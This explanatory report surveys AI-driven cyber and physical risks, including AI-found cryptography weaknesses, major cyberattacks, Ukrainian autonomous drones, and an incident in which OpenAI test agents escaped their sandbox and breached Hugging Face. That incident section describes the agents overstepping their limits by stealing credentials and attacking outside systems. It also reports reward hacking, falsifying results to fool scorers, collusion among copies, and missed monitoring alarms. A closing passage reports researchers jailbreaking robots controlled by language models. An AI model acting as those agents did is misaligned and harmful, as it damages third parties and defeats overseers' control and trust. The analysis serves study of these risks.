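Restrictions like these work only while nobody else offers the same ability freely. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found that the best such model at the time of its tests, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, withholding a model gives everyone else about half a year to prepare.

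### Weaknesses in cryptography

A software maker can patch a faulty program, but a flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is harder to fix. Banks, browsers and governments rely on the same few methods, each based on a calculation that is supposed to be impractical to reverse. If somebody finds a shortcut for reversing one, every system that uses that method has to switch to another.

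AI models have started to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The second works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

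On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected.

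The companies did not name the methods or explain how much of the work the models had done. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, but two things suggest they are not trivial. Both companies brought forward their switch to the newer standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Such a switch is laborious, and a company has little reason to rush it for show. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which the companies had told first, also warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

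The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks.

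### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking the ExploitGym test.

OpenAI runs the test to learn what its models can do before it decides which safeguards they need. In early July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that it did not intend to release. The research model's training had made it unusually persistent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of copies of these models as agents, each with its own task and its own *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents could, however, fetch software packages from one shared server inside OpenAI.

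There had been warnings. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found and answered such notes, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server.

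A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it with some of the holes closed. Testing resumed on 7 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined records from about 1,300 agents, including their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

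On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By then, agents had bypassed the repairs and could reach the internet again.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took confidential data, including passwords, from Hugging Face's servers in another attack. At about four that afternoon, agents began running their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to holding administrator rights over several groups of machines.

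A large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July by cancelling the stolen credentials. One agent that lost access treated the loss as a fault in an overloaded service and waited for the service to recover.

### Scale and losses

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face, in its own analysis, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

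OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and private data, including a 731-megabyte file from another cybersecurity test. The agents altered one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live systems. They also used stolen or exposed credentials on other companies' services, mostly to store material and relay traffic.

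Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and reports no evidence that anyone tampered with its public models or datasets. If the agents had altered those, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried the leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked analysis of the malicious code. The filters could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, so they hindered efforts to repair the damage. Hugging Face used GLM instead.

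### The delay

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July and attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI traced the attack to itself largely by luck. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator rights and spread into OpenAI's cloud systems, which set off an alarm. While cleaning up on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of them as stolen by its intruder. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its part in the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI knew it was responsible.

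OpenAI's discovery came nine days after the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face and more than three weeks after the first alarm. The people who handled the June alarm had seen the message board and connected it to the test, but they did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought, and it calculates that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for.

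### Why the agents did it

The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions online. Some agents were, but Wijk and colleagues found that another motive was more important.

Many agents had tasks with no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the flaws in the test cannot be exploited in the intended way. These tasks led agents to use the board. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's runs made up 93% of the tasks discussed there.

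Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce a correct flag without attacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes AI judges that check how an agent obtained its flag, and concluded that a flag obtained by cheating would not count. They spent the next several days looking for a way to fool the judges. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scoring worked.

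OpenAI's version of the test had no such judges. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out on the first night, so attacking Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating. Nobody has established whether the attack raised any agent's score. Many of the agents probably stopped before they could submit an answer, and those that searched Hugging Face's systems for a connection to their targets found none.

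Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The agents' chains of thought show that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the shared effort to cheat, and because of what Wijk and colleagues call a general inclination to help their peers.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. In at least 96 of the records, they falsified the results of their own actions, always as a small test of a technique for misleading the scorer. They rarely showed interest in deceiving people.

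OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. Training rewards models for completing tasks, and sometimes they find a way to get the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

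The account of the agents' motives relies heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used it because the records were far too long for three people to read. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main facts do not depend on its analysis, because OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's own evidence support them separately.

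### How much the incident proves

The incident is a real case of an AI causing harm through a network. People had told the agents to attack a program in a sandbox. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to and against the test's instructions, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. They needed no body or human helper, but they relied on credentials that people had carelessly left exposed and on flaws in both companies' systems.

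It also bears on whether copies of an AI system would work together, as Karnofsky's argument assumes. These copies did, without being asked. They divided up the work and shared tools, and some persuaded agents with little time left to sacrifice their own tasks to gain information. But some agents impersonated others, and some disputes escalated into conflict. The copies were also cooperating to pass a test, which many of them had been told to do anyway. Agreeing on a plan against the people who run them would be a much larger step.

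The aim was narrow in other ways too. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights because these might help with the test. When the search of Hugging Face's systems turned up nothing useful, the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest. Nobody was physically hurt, and the agents' goal did not require hurting anyone. The case shows what AI agents can do in pursuit of a trivial goal, but it is only indirect evidence of what they would do in pursuit of a larger one.

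The agents were also running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. The company had switched off the filters that block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. In experiments after the incident, agents given OpenAI's standard product instructions and software attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Even if they hold up, they are only partly reassuring, because developers routinely remove such safeguards to test their strongest models, including models they never release. The main protection during those tests is the isolation of the test environment, which failed in July.

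OpenAI was not the only organisation to have this problem. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. AISI also found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

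## How much damage cyberattacks do, and what limits it

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled, but as far as is known they did little damage. The damage from an intrusion depends on what the intruder wants, what the compromised computers are connected to, and how long the victim can manage without them. Past cyberattacks, which people mostly carried out without AI, are the best guide to how much harm AI might add.

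### The costliest attacks

These five attacks are among the most expensive on record:

| Attack | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military malware aimed at Ukraine wiped computers at companies around the world | About $10 billion |
| Binance, 2026 | Hackers emptied wallets at the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange | $6.3 billion stolen, of which about $2.9 billion was frozen or intercepted |
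| WannaCry, 2017 | Malware scrambled files on more than 200,000 computers | Up to $4 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals shut down a company that processes US medical payments | About $3 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | An intrusion stopped a British carmaker's production for about five weeks | About £1.9 billion |

The figures measure different things. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate, while the Change Healthcare figure is what its owner, UnitedHealth, reported for 2024. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, included suppliers' losses in its estimate for Jaguar Land Rover. The Binance thieves moved money from one owner to another, whereas NotPetya destroyed computer systems that companies had to replace.

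The NotPetya malware caused such large losses more because many companies relied on the same software than because any one break-in was skillful. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it then spread by itself through the networks of companies that used the program, including foreign firms with a single office in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall software on about 45,000 computers.

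### Hospitals, electricity and water

*Ransomware* is malware that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. When it hits a hospital, staff lose access to patient records and test results, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. Deaths are hard to attribute to an attack because the patients were already ill. In 2020 ransomware disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital, so an ambulance crew took a woman to a more distant city, and she died. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. A London hospital trust has since found that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a 2024 attack on its laboratory provider, contributed to a patient's death.

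Looking at single cases probably misses most of the harm. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay used records from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total for all patients must be higher. But researchers at Imperial College London found no measurable rise in deaths at the English hospitals that WannaCry hit.

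Cyberattacks on electricity supplies have been rarer, and the outages they caused have so far been short. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and the power was back within six hours.

Water systems are easier targets, but attackers have done little harm to them. In 2023 hackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff ran the pumps manually. In 2025 intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for four hours but caused no damage. Experts told US lawmakers in May 2026 that AI is making such attacks easier to start and that the water sector remains badly prepared, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing May 26 2026* (2026). Both intrusions exploited weak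 passwords, which supports the experts' point about preparation.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance. Most of it left in about 20 minutes, according to the analytics firm TRM Labs, cited in Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean state group it calls TraderTraitor. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a provocation.

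Binance published its own account of the hack on 3 November, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises. The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs the company's wallets (the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency) tried to install an AI coding tool. He clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered installer, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the company's report. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers already knew his job and who his colleagues were.

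In September they approached another engineer through a genuine job site and interviewed him for a post at a company that did not exist. They gave him a programming exercise, which he downloaded to his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those machines held a credential for launching programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used it to run a script that reached the system that approves transfers.

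Binance has not explained what the AI tool did for the hackers. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that the initial report does not identify which function they abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the hackers may have asked it to do something it had permission to do. A software update would fix a flaw but would not fix excessive permissions.

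Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. In his view, people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI and have mostly neglected what hackers can do with the AI their victims have installed.

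The hackers may have used AI to write the malware or invent the fake company, although Segal is right that the steps did not require it. Landymore wonders whether they fabricated the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that the analytics firm Chainalysis saw thousands of rapid transactions afterwards as a sign of automated money laundering, though ordinary scripts could have made those transactions.

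Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao, who remains a shareholder, responded to the theft by warning that AI makes hacking easier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. He may well be right in general, but AI is a more comfortable explanation of this theft for the company than an overly broad permission on an engineer's laptop. The evidence that AI helped is somewhat stronger for two thefts in April 2026 that together netted almost $600 million. TRM Labs inferred from a leap in sophistication that the hackers had probably used AI to choose targets and design the attacks, the Miami Herald reported.

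One of Binance's safeguards slowed its response. The hackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network to give themselves standing authority over a Binance wallet, so stopping withdrawals did not shut them out. Binance splits its keys among several parties so that nobody can move money alone, and cancelling the hackers' authority also required several parties. According to Mynavi News, Binance cancelled it about four hours after the theft began.

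Binance says that it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replaced 98% of the affected assets with its own money, so customers lost access for a few days but kept their savings. The money the attackers kept may matter more, because cyberattacks may be helping to pay for physical weapons. Geo News' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) quotes Edward Howell of Oxford University, who told the BBC that cyber and cryptocurrency operations fund around 40% to 50% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

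### What keeps the harm down

The simplest protection is to keep a system off the internet. Binance lost money from its "hot" wallets, which are online so that customers can withdraw quickly. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) contrasts these with "cold" wallets, whose keys stay offline but which are slower to withdraw from. Industrial plants also give up convenience to keep systems offline, though Stuxnet showed that isolated systems can still be infected.

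Obscurity also protects industrial systems. A power station may run on decades-old controllers that few people understand, in a configuration used nowhere else. An intruder who reaches the controls may not know which command would do harm. This lack of knowledge is a real obstacle, but AI systems are good at supplying what is missing.

Two specialists quoted by NBC News in April 2026 disagreed about how much these protections help. Bryson Bort, founder of the security company Scythe, thinks the isolation of critical systems makes a doomsday unlikely. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, thinks AI could supply the expertise attackers have lacked.

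Healey and Bort are partly talking about different obstacles. Better expertise does not give an attacker a connection to a plant that is truly offline, so Healey's argument does not refute the strongest part of Bort's. But many plants are less isolated than their owners believe, because someone has added a remote connection for maintenance. At those plants, expertise is the main thing an attacker still lacks. The evidence in these cases favours Healey, since AI systems have already identified a Mexican water utility's controls and completed a simulated industrial attack. Bort is still probably right that a doomsday is unlikely, since it would take many successful attacks at once on plants that differ from one another. A damaging attack on one poorly isolated plant is much more likely.

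Once an attack succeeds, the damage depends on how quickly the victim recovers. The Ukrainian power companies recovered quickly because they had people who could drive to a substation and knew which switch to close. Better AI on the attacker's side does not weaken this protection, but an operator that has cut those jobs to save money, or replaced the switches with ones that only a computer can work, would take longer to recover.

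Backups do the same for data. NotPetya wiped nearly all of the servers that recorded who was allowed to do what on Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that office offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network. Careful intruders now look for backups first and destroy them. Backups also can't undo the theft of medical records or cryptocurrency.

The last limit is the attacker's own interest. Criminals who want a ransom need a victim who can still pay, and they need to avoid becoming a police priority. The gang that disabled the Düsseldorf hospital had meant to attack the university, and it handed over the decryption key when police explained the mistake. In 2021 another gang gave Ireland's health service a decryption key without payment, though restoring the systems still took about four months.

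This restraint depends on the attacker's motive. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers built no working way to restore the files, because they wanted destruction. A misaligned AI might also have no use for a ransom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage because damage would not have helped them pass a test. That is weaker protection than an attacker's interest in the victim's survival.

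### The race between attack and defence

Many attacks depend on a race that begins when somebody finds a flaw in widely used software. If an attacker finds it, they then have to build a working exploit. If a defender finds it, the software's maker has to write a fix, and then every user has to install it.

AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities for attackers and defenders alike. Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), a commentary from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, cites a model that found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system that experts have audited unusually closely. The commentary argues that this favours defenders, who know their own code, records and history better than any outsider. That is a good argument for a company with a strong security team, but Binance's experience complicates it, because an internal AI tool that knows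 a company's systems could be equally useful to an intruder who takes control of it.

Building an exploit used to take rare skill, but the best models can now do it cheaply, at least in tests without an active defender. Writing fixes is also getting faster. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that automated systems from seven teams found 54 flaws in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers counted 43 successful repairs.

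Installing the fix is the slow part of repairing a software flaw. A hospital cannot restart its scanners whenever an update arrives, and a factory has to check that the new version will not stop the production line. Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry 59 days before the attack, and NotPetya used the same flaw 105 days after the fix came out. Repairs are still slow and often incomplete. In its 2025 study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in their internet-facing devices, and that the median repair took 32 days.

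A fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the mistake was. Suppose that attackers once needed 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and that a typical company also took 30 days to install it. The company would have been just about safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even if AI has also cut the time needed to write the fix from a week to an hour. These numbers are invented, but equal help to both sides can still favour the attacker in this way, because the defender still has to install the fix.

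The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches the same view for the near term. The Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a small group of experts for a rapid consultation that makes no formal findings. The experts expect attackers to gain first because AI lets them scout targets, find flaws and deceive staff in fewer steps and less time. Defenders need to coordinate between teams to monitor systems, check alerts and install fixes, and a careless fix can break the system it protects. One of the experts, Nadya Bliss, told ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a fairly sophisticated attacker.

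The experts think the advantage could move to defenders in the longer term. AI systems could continuously search an organisation's own software for flaws, repair them, and watch for intruders. Defenders would gain more than attackers as these tools improve, because an organisation can see all of its own network and an attacker usually cannot. The experts say this shift depends on investment and better incentives, and they describe it as the challenge of the next several years. Their forecast for attackers deserves more confidence because it is based on things that are already happening, while their forecast for defenders depends on organisations doing something that many have put off for decades.

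Attackers have the edge in breaking in, because defenders must protect everything and an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is often taken to mean that attackers always have the edge, but once inside, an intruder has to take many steps without being noticed, and the defender needs to catch only one of them. This helps only organisations that are watching for intruders. The Binance hackers, for example, went unnoticed for weeks.

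Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to let them search for flaws and write fixes before attackers had a comparable model. IAPS, a think tank, calls this general approach *differential access*.

The programme helps most with the steps that AI had already made faster. When Anthropic announced it, the company said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. Many of the reports were presumably recent, but the figure suggests that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck. The head start is also short, at about half a year. That is ample time for an organisation that installs fixes in 32 days, but it doesn't help those that never install them, which often include small utilities and hospitals with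 old equipment. The National Academies likewise expect limits on access to give defenders more time but not to last.

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged company boards to act within months, not years. Aspen Digital, which reports the appeal, calls the practice of finding, disclosing and repairing flaws one after another over weeks or months "fundamentally broken". That is probably right for systems connected to the internet. But faster repair would not have stopped the attackers who got into Binance by deceiving engineers, or those who got into Change Healthcare by using a stolen password on a login page that required no second proof of identity.

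### How large and how often

Losses from cyberattacks are very uneven. North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 100 incidents since 2017, according to TRM Labs. The theft from Binance accounts for almost half of that. The 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the previous record at $1.46 billion, accounts for more than a tenth. The other 98 thefts average about $50 million each, less than a hundredth of the Binance theft, so a typical theft is a poor guide to the worst case.

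Attacks costing more than $2 billion are no longer exceptional. The five listed above happened within ten years, three of them in the last three years. The chance of at least one more in the next three years is about 78% at the ten-year rate and about 95% at the recent rate. These figures are rough because the sample is tiny and the list is incomplete, but another multi-billion-dollar attack before the end of 2029 looks very likely with or without further progress in AI.

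A much larger event is possible, but none has happened. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled malware that damaged 50 power generators in the north-eastern United States and left 93 million people without electricity. It put the cost to the US economy at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, and described the scenario as improbable but technically possible. Deaths would depend on the weather and how long the power stayed off. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when many homes had no electricity for days. A long blackout across a bigger region could kill more, perhaps thousands. To cause one, attackers would have to reach isolated systems, operate unfamiliar equipment and defeat manual recovery at many sites at about the same time.

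Over the next three years, AI is likely to increase the number of costly attacks more than the size of the worst one. It lowers the cost of skilled work, so more people can attempt intrusions and each can try more targets. More attempts also raise the risk of a catastrophe, though from a low level. A bad cyber event in this period would most likely cost billions of dollars and contribute to a few deaths, mainly among hospital patients.

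## Physical threats from weapons, robots and pathogens

Cyberattacks have so far killed people only indirectly, mostly by delaying hospital care, whereas armed drones and viruses can kill directly. The physical threats that people associate with AI are at very different stages. Autonomous weapons have begun to kill people, though apparently in small numbers. General-purpose robots have done little harm, mainly because they can do little outside settings arranged for them. An engineered pathogen could kill far more people than either, but nobody is known to have made one with AI's help.

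### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. Whoever launches it does not choose or know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Landmines more or less fit this definition, so the idea is old. AI adds weapons that can fly and search for targets.

Most AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine do less than that. An operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds. Soldiers call this *last-mile autonomy*. Both armies adopted it because radio jamming by the other side cuts many drones off from their pilots before they arrive. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according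 to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on guidance module for drones from $150, Hindustan Times reports. By the company's own figures, a drone with the module costs at most a fifth more and hits its target at least twice as often. Once a drone has a camera and a small computer, letting it choose its own target mostly requires a software change.

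Russia appears to have made that change. On 6 July 2026 its forces launched about six drones at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old accounting student and two men aged 41 and 48 died.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found evidence that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. They contained Nvidia minicomputers of a type that retails from $249. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed what to attack.

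Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, though the newspaper's reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was flying the aircraft, but a drone without an antenna could be heading for fixed coordinates. The claim that it chose a target therefore depends on the code, which outsiders have not examined.

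The drone's choice was also narrower than the headlines suggest. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose the aim point, probably the propane tanks. This is misuse in the broad sense, since Russia's forces intended to attack a place where civilians would be. The miss was an ordinary error, and nothing suggests that the software pursued a goal of its own.

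Ukraine may have gone further in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in 2026 that ten drones had cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked without any human decision. Piloted drones sent to look at the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", he told New Scientist in an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the country officially has no such weapons in service. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells drones. But a former Ukrainian defence minister has said that the armed forces are testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, so the claim is at least plausible.

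Other armies have automated different steps. The investigative outlet +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that Israel used software to generate and rank targets in Gaza, which officers then approved. Israel's military disputes this and describes one of the systems as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that carry out a human pilot's general instructions, and Chinese state television has shown one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. The main differences concern who picks the target and who steers the weapon at the end:

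| Case | Who picks the specific target | Who steers the final approach |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's targeting software, as reported | Software proposes, an officer approves | A conventional weapon or its crew |
| Last-mile drones in Ukraine | The operator | Software |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone | Software, near a place that operators chose | Software |
| Ukraine's reported 2024 test | Software | Software |

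The known deaths in Ukraine from weapons that picked their own targets therefore come to about five, and two of those rest on one man's account. The real number is probably higher. McAuliffe writes that such drones are a small share of those in use and that nobody has reliable counts. A drone with no radio link also leaves no video or operator's log, so investigators may never find out how it reached its victim. By comparison, UN monitors attributed hundreds of civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 to short-range drones, nearly all of which had human pilots. For now, the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones there are, not on which of them choose their own targets.

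#### What slows them down

Export controls have done little to slow autonomous weapons. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but buyers can get them on resale markets. No international export regime covers autonomy software for small drones.

Factories and explosives are a bigger constraint, especially for anyone who isn't a government. Somebody must build each drone, arm it and bring it within range, and it can explode only once. Advanced aircraft take even longer to build. The US Air Force wants more than 150 of its uncrewed jets by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each.

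Armies also have selfish reasons to keep a person involved. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that when a drone flies 200 km by itself, errors can build up until the drone threatens its own side's troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. This reason is weaker when an army fires into an enemy city and cares little about whom it hits.

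Law is unlikely to restrain autonomous weapons within three years. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, met in Geneva. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the states settled for two years of work on an "instrument" whose legal force they have yet to decide, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If they agree on a treaty in late 2028, governments will still have to ratify it.

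A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that picks its own targets can have the same body, camera and computer as one that needs an operator to pick them. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done only because the Russians had left its computer unencrypted.

Fighting could also escalate before any officer could stop it if automated weapons on both sides responded to each other without waiting for approval. Small Wars Journal compares this to the sudden crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets. This is speculation so far, but it would be a harm that neither side intended and no single system caused.

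### Robots and driverless cars

General-purpose robots are far less advanced than drones. The most ambitious are humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs. In one of the better-documented trials, which ended in 2025, the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work was useful but limited to one task in one place. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid in 2025, it said that a person would remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

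Robots do better when people arrange the surroundings for them. In biology laboratories, AI systems can already plan some procedures and have machines carry them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of research on AI and biological threats, describes a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people did by hand, while AI agents wrote its instructions and checked for errors. The robot worked at a bench with supplies that people had bought, and it could not have gone out to buy them itself.

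Connecting robots to language models creates a new way to misuse robots. Developers train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether those refusals would hold when a language model controlled a robot. They attacked a commercially available robot dog, a wheeled robot, and driving software in simulation, and their method often succeeded on every attempt. The systems accepted instructions to run into pedestrians, block an emergency exit and look for the place where a bomb would hurt the most people.

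Nobody was in danger in these experiments, and the models are now old, so the success rate is a poor guide to current products. But the experiments still show that a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may not behave safely when it controls a machine. A robot dog weighs about 15 kg and runs on a battery, and a person nearby can usually stop it. It could carry a weapon, but most of the danger would then come from the weapon.

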